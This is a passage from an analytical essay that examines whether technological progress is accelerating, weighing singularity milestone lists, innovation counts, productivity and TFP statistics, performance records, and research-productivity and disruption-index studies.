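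Schmidhuber suspected that people and history books give equal space to periods that get longer the further back they lie. The time from two to four lifetimes ago, for example, would get as much room as the time from one to two. This habit would turn almost any history into a list with halving gaps. A historian in 1525 might have noted the printing press in 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, also admitted that he would very much like to be alive for the event he was predicting. He has still kept the pattern, and *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* extends it back to the Big Bang.

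Modis's method comes close to building this habit into the data. He sorted his 302 dates into time buckets that get longer further back in time, chosen so that each contained one cluster of events, and made each cluster a milestone. This would tend to space the milestones at a roughly constant ratio even if the original dates were much less regular.

Some of the original lists are less regular. Sagan's Cosmic Calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year, so each second represents about 475 years. For the time since the first Sumerian and Egyptian dynasties, it has eleven entries at intervals of 400 to 500 years, or about one per second. The list therefore shows no acceleration in almost five thousand years. Modis suspected that Sagan was filling in his calendar second by second. In the Britannica list, the nine events between the arrival of plants on land 420 million years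 ago and the mass extinction 66 million years ago come 10 to 74 million years apart, and the gaps don't shrink. According to Korotayev's formula, the first gap should have lasted about 200 million years.

None of this rules out that history accelerated. Stone tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years, while machines in use since 1800 have changed much faster. But this comparison is between extremes, and explaining the difference doesn't require a hyperbolic curve or a date for a singularity.

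Lists compiled in other periods could help show whether the hyperbola is real or arises because compilers remember recent events better. If it is real, a compiler in 1900 should have arrived at roughly the same singularity date as one in 2000. If it comes from memory, the date should depend on when the compiler lived. Korotayev mentions that Henry Adams, in 1909, calculated a date of 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. The first result supports the memory explanation and the second supports a real hyperbola, so deciding between them would take many more old chronologies.

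### Two lists compiled separately

Korotayev's best reply is that Modis and Panov worked independently. Modis lived in Geneva and used only works in English. Of Panov's 30 sources, 18 were works in Russian by Russian scientists. The two men had no source in common. Korotayev had doubts about both lists, including many of the dates, and took them seriously only after he saw that they led to nearly the same equation.

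This shows that neither man copied the other, but both may still have recorded recent events in more detail than older ones. Any two lists with roughly constant ratios also lead to an exponent near 1, so the agreement between the exponents adds little. The agreement between the dates is also less impressive than it looks, because Panov had calculated 2004 from his own list by a different method, and Korotayev grants that the match involves a high degree of coincidence.

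The two lists also differ on what the turning points were. Korotayev finds that only one event, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Korotayev presents the mismatch as proof that the lists were compiled independently. But if history had some two dozen turning points that clearly stood out, two careful compilers should have found mostly the same ones.

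Every event in Modis's list is between one and a half and four times as old as the next. Spacing this even is more likely to come from the compiler than from random sampling. If each man had drawn a different random sample from a much larger set of events that really do get denser towards the present, the spacing would be far less even, and two events would often fall close together.

### Innovations per head

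Chronologies of science and technology list many more events from recent centuries, but the best-known study of one found a decline in innovation per person. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, divided the yearly number by world population, and fitted a curve that peaks in 1873. He concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, or that people were approaching the limits of the human brain, and estimated that 85% of the possible progress had already happened.

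The number of innovations per head is different from the speed of progress. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew by more. Multiplying his curve by world population gives about 22 important events a year in 1873, 33 in 1950 and 41 around 1980, followed by a decline. His figures therefore imply that progress accelerated in the weak sense for about a century after the supposed peak in 1873. There is no sign of strong acceleration, since he found that the level of technology grew by a steady 0.7% a year from 1453 to 1873, doubling about once a century.

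He forecast that by 2024 the rate would fall below the Dark Ages peak of three events a year per billion people. With today's population, that rate would still produce about 24 important events a year, compared with less than one a year in the Dark Ages.

Dividing by population helps answer a different question, how productive the average person is. Even then, population growth in countries with few laboratories lowers the average without making any inventor less productive. The abstract of Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, accordingly describes a decline in the percentage of people who produce innovations. Huebner tried to avoid the problem by using American patents per American, which peaked in 1916. Reason (2005) reported that this rate had fallen by half by 1985 but recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999, a recovery that is hard to reconcile with a theory of limits.

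Bunch and Hellemans's chronology is biased in both directions. It lists 37 events involving space shuttle missions, and Huebner argues that such entries inflate the recent figures and hide part of the decline. But a book has limited space. If important events doubled every 15 years, the last 15 years would need about half the book, and few editors would allow that. A printed chronology will therefore tend to show steady or slowing progress, whatever the true rate.

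Other inventories resemble Huebner's. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 between his index and the figures in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, which ranks scientists and artists up to 1950 by how much space reference works give them. This is good evidence that historians agree with one another, but they may also overlook the same things. Murray's cut-off reduces the risk of overrating the recent past but leaves out the whole computer age.

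The writer Holden Karnofsky compiled data of this kind for both science and art. In Cold Takes' *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, he found that the most highly regarded figures come disproportionately from long ago. His explanations include that innovation resembles mining, where the easiest finds go first, and that critics have bad taste. After readers responded, he wrote in Cold Takes' *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven?"* that he had given too little weight to bad taste, which probably affects the science data too, though less than the art data. Reputations take time to grow, so counting admired scientists puts recent ones at a disadvantage, while listing milestones favours recent events.

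*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* contradicts Huebner with a much larger count. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify 54,079 technological innovations in the English Wikipedia, and found that the number per head worldwide has risen enormously over the very long run. In the United States it has increased steadily for more than two centuries, including decades when patents per head were falling. In Britain it has stagnated since the first industrial revolution, and in Germany and France it fell after the Second World War.

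Wikipedia has no page limit, so it avoids one problem with printed chronologies. Its volunteers may still be more inclined to write about a microprocessor from 1990 than a loom from 1790. Buera and colleagues checked their counts against patent applications by comparing countries between 1960 and 1999, so their check can't show whether Wikipedia covers 1850 as thoroughly as 1990.

### What a fair list would need

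Anyone compiling such a list would have to set the selection rules, including how finely to divide events, before seeing any dates. Otherwise "the origin of life" and "the Internet" can each count as one event while the space shuttle counts as 37. Buera and colleagues come closest to this because they applied the same filters to every article.

The judges would also have to score events without knowing when they happened, which none of these compilers tried. They could read descriptions with the names and dates removed, such as "a process that cut the cost of this metal by four-fifths within ten years". Experts would recognise many famous cases, but most of the 54,079 innovations are not famous.

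Finally, every event would need the same delay before anyone scored it. Buera and colleagues stop at 1999 to give Wikipedia's editors time to catalogue recent work, but people have still had a century less to judge an invention from 1995 than one from 1895. A fairer method would score each event using reference works published, say, 30 years later. Judges would then use books from 1925 for an 1895 invention and books from 2025 for a 1995 one. Under that rule, the AI milestone that Modis dates to 2023 could not be scored until 2053.

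## Income, productivity and what technology can do

Economists measure what all inventions together allow people to produce, rather than rating them one at a time. If a new technique gets more out of the same work and materials, incomes rise, even if historians barely mention its inventor. This approach values knowledge by its effects, so it gives no weight to a discovery that nobody uses and treats a country's adoption of a fifty-year-old method as progress.

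### DeLong's index

Income alone is a poor measure for most of history, because better techniques usually led to more people instead of richer ones. If farmers adopt a better plough and the population then grows until everyone is as poor as before, income per head shows no progress, although the same land now feeds more people. DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, therefore combines income and population in what he calls a "very crude" index of the value of the world's technology:

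H = average income per head × √population.

Average income is about 9 times its 1870 level and population about 6 times, according to The Overshoot's *"Slouching Towards Utopia" and "The Long 20th Century"*, a review of DeLong's history of the twentieth century. H has therefore risen by a factor of 9 × √6, or roughly 22. DeLong's newer estimate is 27 for 2024. He estimates that H rose only 16-fold between 8000 BC and 1870.

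He puts the growth rate of H at 0.45% a year before 1870 and at least 2.1% afterwards. The first figure doesn't match his table, which gives 0.33% for 1770 to 1870, but the increase is large either way.

The square root reflects an assumption about scarcity: if population quadruples and technology stays the same, income per head halves, because more people have to share the same land and minerals. If resources were unlimited, extra people would not lower anyone's income, and income per head alone would measure technology. If extra people produced nothing, the right measure would be total output. The square root is halfway between these extremes. DeLong says he is not firmly committed to it and asks whether anyone has a better idea.

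The choice makes a considerable difference. The table below is based on the assumptions that the 9-fold and 6-fold increases took 150 years and that world population grew by about 0.5% a year from 1770 to 1870.

| Power of population | Increase since 1870 | Growth per year, 1770–1870 | Growth per year since 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (income per head) | 9-fold | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| ½ (DeLong's index) | 22-fold | 0.3% | 2.1% |
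| 1 (total output) | 54-fold | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The break around 1870 appears whichever power is used, but the growth rate rises about fifteenfold in the first row and less than fivefold in the last. There is also no reason why the same power should apply for ten thousand years. The economic historian Joel Mokyr notes in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017) that land now accounts for a tiny share of Western output. If land no longer limits incomes, the square root exaggerates recent progress, and the modern growth rate is closer to 1.5%.

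DeLong's approximate dates for each doubling of H describe exponential growth after the jump to a faster rate, rather than continuing acceleration. The dates are 1870, 1905, 1930, 1965, 2000 and 2035, the last of which is a projection. The gaps are 35, 25, 35, 35 and 35 years, whereas on a hyperbola each gap would be half the one before. In *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress*, a 2022 interview for Conversations with Tyler, he gives a growth rate of 1.7% a year for 1870 to 1913, which implies about 2.3% a year since then. So there was some further acceleration after the jump, though he also mentions a possible slowdown after 2006.

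H measures the spread of technology as well as its invention. DeLong's *How Much Wealthier Are We Today þan Our Counterparts of the Past* reports that average income in India did not grow between 1800 and 1920, but has grown by 4.13% a year since 1985. Much of that growth came from methods that richer countries already used. The world index could therefore keep rising steadily for decades even if people were inventing less.

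### American income since 1870

To separate invention from catching up, economists often look only at the richest countries, usually the United States, where people can't copy much from anyone ahead of them. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2015) shows that American output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in constant dollars. It grew nearly 17-fold, at a steady rate of about 2% a year.

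| Period | Growth of US output per person, per year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% |
| 1995–2007 | 2.13% |

Jones warns against reading the first two rows as mild acceleration, because growth since 1950 has gone up and down. Official figures for the years after his table ends, 2007 to 2025, show growth of about 1.2% a year, lower than in any of these periods.

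Assuming exponential growth has worked well for forecasting income. Jones calculated that a constant growth rate fitted to the years from 1880 to 1929 would have predicted income in 1987 to within about 5%, even though the Depression, a world war, antibiotics, jet aircraft and the computer all came in between.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's newest essay on this puzzle. After listing electric light, the combustion engine, the transistor, the internet and others, he remarks that "apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate". This could mean that inventions matter less than people think, or that the economy needed all of them just to keep growing at 2%. The second reading fits Jones (2023), who argues that rising education and research effort, neither of which can rise forever, have supported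 American growth.

Income growth does accelerate in the nineteenth century if the series starts early enough. In Jones's data, income per head in Western Europe and the United States combined grew by 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24% from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94% from 1900 to 2006. The growth rate rose about eightfold after 1820, which is acceleration in the strong sense. This is better evidence that something began in the nineteenth century than any count of papers. But most of the rise in the growth rate was over by 1900, and at the frontier the rate has hardly changed since 1870.

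The steadiness of American growth is partly luck. Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013), also by DeLong, discusses the policy writer Brink Lindsey's argument that the 2% has several sources whose ups and downs tended to cancel out. About 0.3 percentage points came from a larger share of the population working, another 0.3 from more schooling, and 0.6 to 1.0 from machines and buildings, which leaves only 0.4 to 0.8 for innovation. Total growth can therefore stay constant while innovation speeds up or slows down, and economists use total factor productivity to find out which is happening.

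### The mid-century peak in productivity

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Jones's estimates for American business since 1948 have an early peak:

| Period | Output per hour, growth per year | Part due to TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3% | 3.2 points |
| 1973–1990 | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| 1990–1995 | 1.6% | 0.7 points |
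| 1995–2000 | 3.0% | 2.3 points |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 2.2 points |
| 2007–2013 | 1.7% | 1.1 points |

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the peak was exceptional. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* he argues that electricity, cars and the other great inventions of 1870 to 1970 "could only happen once". Freethink's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* answers that this is true of all inventions. That's fair, but Gordon is claiming that nothing since has been as valuable. Productivity growth since 1973 is consistent with his claim, but also with a long pause, which the recovery after 1995 briefly seemed to end.

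According to the official US series, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP outside farming grew by 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2007, 0.6% from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0% from 2019 to 2025, with growth of 0.8% in 2025. These figures are lower than Jones's partly because he also credits TFP with the extra investment that better technology causes.

Productivity growth has picked up a little since 2019. Output per hour grew by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown by 2.2% a year since. The first estimate for the year to the third quarter of 2026, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is about the same. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* puts the current trend slightly higher, at 2.5%, which would rival the period from 1997 to 2005, but notes that nothing in recent decades has matched the boom from the mid-1940s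 to the mid-1960s.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon (2022) proposes in *Additive Growth* that TFP rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, which would explain the slowdown. If American TFP was 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That was 2.45% in the first year, but by the late 1980s TFP had doubled, so the same increase was only about 1.2%. On this view, the speed of progress stayed the same and the growth rate fell because the stock got bigger, as in the library example.

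Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who know the data since 1947. One assumes that growth will continue at the average percentage rate, and the other assumes that it will continue by the average absolute amount. Both models fit the years before 1983 about equally well, but the additive forecast was much closer to what happened between 1984 and 2019.

He then repeated the exercise for 23 countries between 1890 and 2019. For each year, he estimated the current trend from past data, giving more weight to recent years, and forecast TFP ten years ahead. The additive model was more accurate in every country, and the exponential model's errors were typically 30 to 60% larger. For the United States alone, they were 25 to 40% larger.

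Some of this advantage comes from countries that were catching up. Japan and much of Europe grew fast after the war while they adopted American methods, so any model that extended their percentage growth rates was bound to forecast too much growth. The American result doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Philippon also compares only a straight line and an exponential, and a curve between them might forecast better than either.

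The additions have changed at different times in different places. This table gives the average yearly increase in TFP, measured in units of the American level in 1947:

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |

In the euro area and Japan, the speed of progress fell by more than half, a larger slowdown than Philippon would expect from the end of catching up. Neither shows even the weak acceleration that is barely visible in the United States and Sweden.

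Over longer periods, Philippon finds straight lines that occasionally become steeper. British income per head has breaks in the late seventeenth century and around 1830, and American TFP has one around 1930, which he connects with the widespread use of electricity. Ever steeper lines are acceleration in the weak sense, like the segments Kang and colleagues found in citation networks. But about three breaks in four centuries are too few to say much about when the next will come.

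Philippon asks what would have happened if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come in the 1910s. If growth is exponential, every later advance builds on the earlier one, and TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour twice as high. If growth is additive, TFP would be about 10% higher and output per hour about 15% higher. He finds the exponential result wildly implausible, but that is an appeal to intuition, and someone who believes in strong feedback could accept the larger number.

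When TFP growth is additive, incomes rise by a larger dollar amount each year, but their percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The dollar gains increase because better technology makes it worth investing in more machines, so output per hour rises faster than TFP. With the capital share that Philippon uses, doubling TFP multiplies output per hour by about 2.7.

Knowledge may still be growing exponentially, because Philippon points out in a footnote that exponential growth in knowledge produces linear growth in TFP if TFP is the logarithm of knowledge. He takes one possible reason for this relation from Jones, in whose model researchers draw ideas at random and firms use only the best one found so far. As ideas accumulate, it takes more and more draws to beat the current best. For a suitable distribution of quality, each doubling of the number of ideas improves the best by the same amount.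 Rescher proposed the same relation between literature and knowledge, but Jones's model also offers a mechanism.

American TFP has grown slightly faster since 2019 than Philippon's linear model predicts. His figures put TFP at about 2.76 in 2019, so the model's yearly increase of 0.0245 would be growth of 0.9%. Official growth was 1.0% a year, or about 1.3% after adding improvements in the skills of the workforce, which Philippon includes in TFP and the official figure leaves out. But the six years include a pandemic, and Philippon reckons that it takes at least ten years of forecasts to tell his model from an exponential.

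### The price of light

Everything so far assumes that the statistics are right. Statisticians compare output in different years by dividing spending by a price index, so if the index misses a fall in prices, recorded output is too low. New products are the main difficulty. Suppose candles get 20% cheaper, then people switch to lamps that give ten times as much light for the money, and then lamps get 20% cheaper. An index that follows first the price of candles and then the price of lamps leaves out the gain from the switch, so it records a total fall of 36% when the price of light has fallen by almost 94%.

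The economist William Nordhaus studied the history of lighting by tracking the price of light instead of the price of candles or bulbs. According to *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?* (DeLong, 1998), Nordhaus found that ordinary indexes would miss an extraordinary leap in productivity each time one kind of lighting replaced another.

DeLong gives other examples of what the figures leave out. The banker Nathan Rothschild, the richest man of the early nineteenth century, died of an abscess that ten dollars' worth of antibiotics would cure today. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*, a visitor to the year 2000 hears an orchestra by telephone and says that music at home, on demand, would have been "the limit of human felicity" in his own time.

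These omissions can be large. Measured American productivity grew by about 1.6% a year after the Civil War, enough for three doublings by 1998. The Boskin Commission, which reviewed the consumer price index in the 1990s, thought the official figures understated growth by about 1 point a year. Extending that correction back to the 1860s would give five doublings, a 32-fold rise instead of an 8-fold one.

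But adding 1 point to every year turns steady growth of 1.6% into steady growth of 2.6%. Progress was faster than recorded, but it didn't accelerate in the strong sense. The bias could hide an acceleration only if it had grown over time.

Measurement error could be hiding an acceleration in productivity only if the error had grown a lot. Output per hour in American business grew by 3.3% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. If true growth was the same in both periods, statisticians must have missed 1.8 percentage points a year more in the later one. Over twelve years that compounds to 24%, so businesses in 2019 would have been producing almost a quarter more per hour than the records show, in addition to whatever statisticians would have missed at the old rate. The gap would have to be even larger if true growth had accelerated.

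Mokyr believes that the gap is growing. He writes that economists designed output statistics for "a wheat-and-steel economy", whereas services now make up 70 to 80% of output, and that the statistics are poor at measuring digital products, better quality and preventive medicine. He accuses his colleagues of "TFP-fetishism" and thinks that faster innovation makes the measurement worse. If he is right, the poor figures since 2006 are weak evidence about invention. The mechanism is plausible, since a free map on a phone adds almost nothing to recorded output but replaces a paper map whose sale was counted.

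Mokyr gives reasons to think the bias is growing but doesn't estimate by how much, and the history of lighting suggests the opposite. DeLong reports that unmeasured progress in lighting was fastest in the fifty years around 1900. Lighting is only one product, but those decades also brought the telephone, recorded music and the car, none of which people could buy in 1870. If the statistics missed more progress around 1900 than they do now, correcting them would make the later slowdown larger.

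Errors can also make recent growth look too fast. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that Americans have received full value for their growing spending on finance, health care and education. DeLong calculates that if much of this spending is waste, official figures have overstated annual growth in income per head by 0.5 percentage points for thirty years, and the true rate was 1.3% instead of 1.8%. He doesn't accept Cowen's gloomy conclusion.

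In his 2024 book, quoted in FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, even Kurzweil grants that measured productivity growth has slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s, and he calls this one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade. Acceleration could be hidden if the statistics understate productivity growth by an increasing amount, but nobody in this debate has measured such a growing bias.

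### Computers, aeroplanes, lifespans and weather forecasts

Directly measuring what machines and medicine can do avoids the need for price indexes. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), the economist John Quiggin noted that his copy of Kurzweil's book on the singularity had taken six weeks to arrive from America. The version in Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) adds that surface mail had not become any faster in a century. But his great-grandfather's only quick link abroad was the telegraph, whereas anyone with an internet connection could now download shelves of books in minutes. Quiggin writes that people whose lives revolve around computers therefore feel that progress is faster than ever, but that outside that narrow sector it "has slowed to a crawl".

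The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, born in 1956, similarly thinks he has seen less technological progress than his parents did, and less still than his grandparents, according to the Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?*. Such impressions may reflect human needs more than technology. In his interview with Cowen, DeLong points out that a society can go only once from losing half its babies before the age of five to losing hardly any. He thinks later growth has been about as fast but means less to people, because the needs it meets are less urgent.

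Performance records are less subjective, but they don't agree with one another:

| What people can do | Record | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 100 million times more power on a desk than in the best machines of the early 1970s | Exponential, doubling about every two years |
| Travel | About 10 mph by coach in 1830, nearly 600 mph by jet in 1958, about the same today | Rapid rise, then flat |
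| Live long | 45 years for women in the leading country in 1840, 85 in 2000 | Straight line |
| Forecast the weather | About one more useful day of forecast per decade since the 1980s | Straight line |

Computing has improved by about 40% a year for half a century. Mokyr repeats a half-joking calculation by DeLong that an iPhone built with 1957 technology would cost $150 trillion and use thirty times as much electricity as the whole world does. Yet Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people are not 100 million times more productive. People still have to do the tasks that computers have not sped up, such as deciding which matrix a computer should invert.

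Passenger speed doubled about every 22 years between the stagecoach and the Boeing 707, but then the doubling stopped. If the trend had continued after 1958, airliners would now fly at well over 4,000 mph. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel to be profitable, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

Weather forecasting shows how exponential progress in one field can become linear progress in another. Forecasters' computers have become far more powerful, but small errors in the starting conditions double roughly every two days as the atmosphere evolves. Each halving of those errors therefore adds about two days of useful forecast, whether the forecast previously reached three days or eight.

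Adult life expectancy behaves similarly. A person's risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age, so halving the risk at every age adds only about eight years of life. A steady percentage fall in death rates therefore produces a linear rise in life expectancy. The choice of unit still matters when progress is measured directly, because the same medical progress is exponential in death rates and linear in years of life.

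In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel took the highest national life expectancy for women in each year and found that it had risen in a straight line since 1840, by about three months a year. This is a period measure, which applies a single year's death rates to a whole imaginary lifetime. A cohort measure follows the people born in a particular year and needs forecasts for those still alive.

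Growth in cohort life expectancy seems to have slowed. In 2025, José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas compared generations in 23 rich countries. Between those born in 1900 and those born in 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each year of birth. For those born from 1939 to 2000, they forecast gains of only two and a half to three and a half months per year of birth. Most of the slowdown comes from smaller improvements in survival at young ages. Medicine and clean water had already prevented most child deaths, so later improvements had to come from old age, where they add fewer years. A breakthrough against ageing could still prove the forecasts wrong, but it would have to come soon to help the older of these generations.

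According to DeLong, life expectancy at birth rose from about 40 years in 1800 to 78 in the United States, and from about 25 to 70 in India. India gained more years even though the United States is still about nine times as rich, so income is a poor guide to this kind of progress too.

Technology appears to be growing exponentially and fast if it is measured by computing, but to have stopped improving in 1958 if it is measured by aeroplanes. A combined measure has to weight the different fields, and the weighting method can itself create acceleration. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist. If computing had that weight and improved by 42% a year while everything else improved by 1%, overall progress would be 1.8% a year. The rate would stay at 1.8% if statisticians kept adjusting the index to hold computing's weight at 2%. If they instead fixed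 the starting amounts and added them up, computing would become a growing share of the total. The combined growth rate would then climb to about 17% after ten years and 40% after twenty, even though computing and everything else each kept improving at a constant rate.

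## Whether each discovery now costs more

The steady doubling of computing power doesn't reveal how many engineers each doubling took. To separate progress from the effort behind it, economists use an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is the growth that each researcher contributes, so total growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. This is true by definition, but it shows that the pace of discovery can rise even as each discovery takes more researchers.

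Suppose a country had 1,000 researchers in 1950 and its stock of knowledge grew by 2% that year. Suppose also that by 2000, each researcher contributes only a quarter as much growth. If the country still has 1,000 researchers, growth falls to 0.5%. With 4,000 it stays at 2%, and with 8,000 it rises to 4%. In every case, a given growth rate takes four times as many researchers as it did in 1950, yet with 8,000 researchers the stock accelerates even in the strong sense.

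### Chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) applied the identity to several parts of the American economy. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For medicine, where spending on each disease is hard to find, they counted publications instead. The figures below come from their 2017 working paper.

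| Area | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn, research on seeds | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
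| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
| All cancers, all publications | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold |

For the whole economy, the measure of progress is the growth rate of total factor productivity. That rate fell by a little under half, so most of the 41-fold decline in research productivity comes from the growth in research effort. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so Americans would have had to double their research effort that often to keep growth constant.

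The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The increase could be anywhere from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which research one counts. An 18-fold increase works out to about 14% more researchers for each doubling than for the one before.

In medicine, drug companies' research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while the yearly number of new drugs showed little trend. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. These figures are less reliable than those for chips, because scientists may have split the same amount of research into more papers. The result for all cancers also depends heavily on whether one counts every publication or only clinical trials.

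The 41-fold figure may also be too high. If the records missed half of the research done in the 1930s, such as work by inventors in sheds, the true fall is about 20-fold. Crowding would also inflate the figure. When many people look for the same idea, doubling their number produces less than twice as many ideas, even if ideas are no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues allow for this in one check by raising effort to the power of three-quarters, which reduces a 23-fold rise in effort to about 10.5-fold and the 41-fold fall in productivity to about 19-fold. But no plausible correction of this kind eliminates a decline this large.

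### Percentages or constant steps

If fifty authors each write one book a year for a library that starts with 1,000 books, their yearly output falls from 5% of the collection to 0.8% after a century. By the measure in the table, their productivity has fallen sixfold, although each still writes one book a year.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so dividing the percentage growth rate by the number of researchers treats exponential growth as the norm. They concede that they use this definition for convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

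The choice of unit matters most for chips. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so one more doubling added 32 million times as many transistors as a doubling did then. That this took 25 times as many researchers, by the post's figure, is hardly surprising. Bloom and colleagues' own numbers show density rising about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore rose about 160,000-fold if progress is counted in transistors, but fell 18-fold if it is counted in doublings.

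The other results still hold. American TFP grew by about 1.5% a year, so it roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, and a 1% gain was about three times as large in absolute terms by the end. If we count TFP growth in constant amounts, as Philippon does, research productivity fell about 14-fold instead of 41-fold. Crop yields roughly doubled, so the same adjustment reduces the declines for corn by about half. The medical figures don't change, because Bloom and colleagues already measured them in new drugs and years of life.

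Progress can be steady despite a 14-fold fall in research productivity. *Draft for comment*, an essay explaining the paper to people outside academic economics, agrees that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. Philippon's finding that American TFP grows by steady additions supports that view.

### Asking scientists about Nobel prizes

In a 2018 article for The Atlantic, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen reported a survey that asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their field was more important. A physicist might choose between the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. In physics, 93 people judged 1,370 pairs, according to the excerpt in Nanopolitan (2018). Each discovery counted towards the decade when scientists made it, not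 when it won the prize.

Clancy's *Science is getting harder* describes a survey in which a decade's score is the probability that respondents would prefer a random discovery from that decade to one from another. Physicists rated the 1910s to the 1930s, the years of the quantum revolution, most highly, and scores have broadly declined since. In chemistry and medicine, by contrast, the second half of the twentieth century scored higher than the first, with no obvious trend within the second half.

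Even scores that stay level suggest that each discovery takes more work, because many more scientists were working by the end of the century. But the survey can't measure total progress, because it yields only a ranking. A year with ten worthy discoveries also gets about as many prizes as a year with one or two, and there is no Nobel prize for mathematics or computing. Physicists may also favour quantum mechanics partly because they all studied it.

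The survey also stops at the 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes the explanation that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize. That count seems too low, since physics prizes had already gone to the discoveries of the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), neutrino oscillations (1998), graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015). But the delay before a prize has grown. Before the 1970s, about 90% of awards went to papers from the previous twenty years, and by 2015 the share was closer to half.

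Clancy reads this as a sign that recent discoveries are less readily recognised as worthy of a Nobel. It could equally mean that winners wait longer because worthy discoveries have become more common while the number of prizes has stayed the same.

### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, uses citations to estimate whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. Suppose paper P cites two older papers, X and Y. Over the next five years, ten papers cite at least one of the three.

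1. Count the later papers that cite P but neither X nor Y. Say there are 5.
2. Count those that cite P and also X or Y. Say there are 2.
3. Count those that cite X or Y but not P. That leaves 3.
4. Subtract the 2 from the 5 and divide by all ten: (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3.

The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites P together with its sources, to 1, when every later paper cites P alone. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes its own sources unnecessary. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which gave chemists and physicists a practical way to calculate how electrons behave, scores −0.22. That paper led to a Nobel prize, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper added little to knowledge.

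In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010. The average fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. Among American patents, it fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the technology. The declines were steepest in the early years. Nature published the study in 2023, and it soon became standard evidence for the view that science is slowing down.

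One reason to doubt that reading is that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents in the study stayed nearly constant from year to year. Average disruptiveness fell because the number of other papers grew so much. If the number of breakthroughs each year is constant, as Rescher proposed for crucial insights, total progress is neither slowing nor accelerating.

Park and colleagues also found that the variety of words in titles declined, and that verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to ones such as "improve" and "enhance". The change in verbs is suggestive, but the loss of variety is weaker evidence. They measured variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, and that ratio tends to fall as the amount of text grows.

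### Missing references

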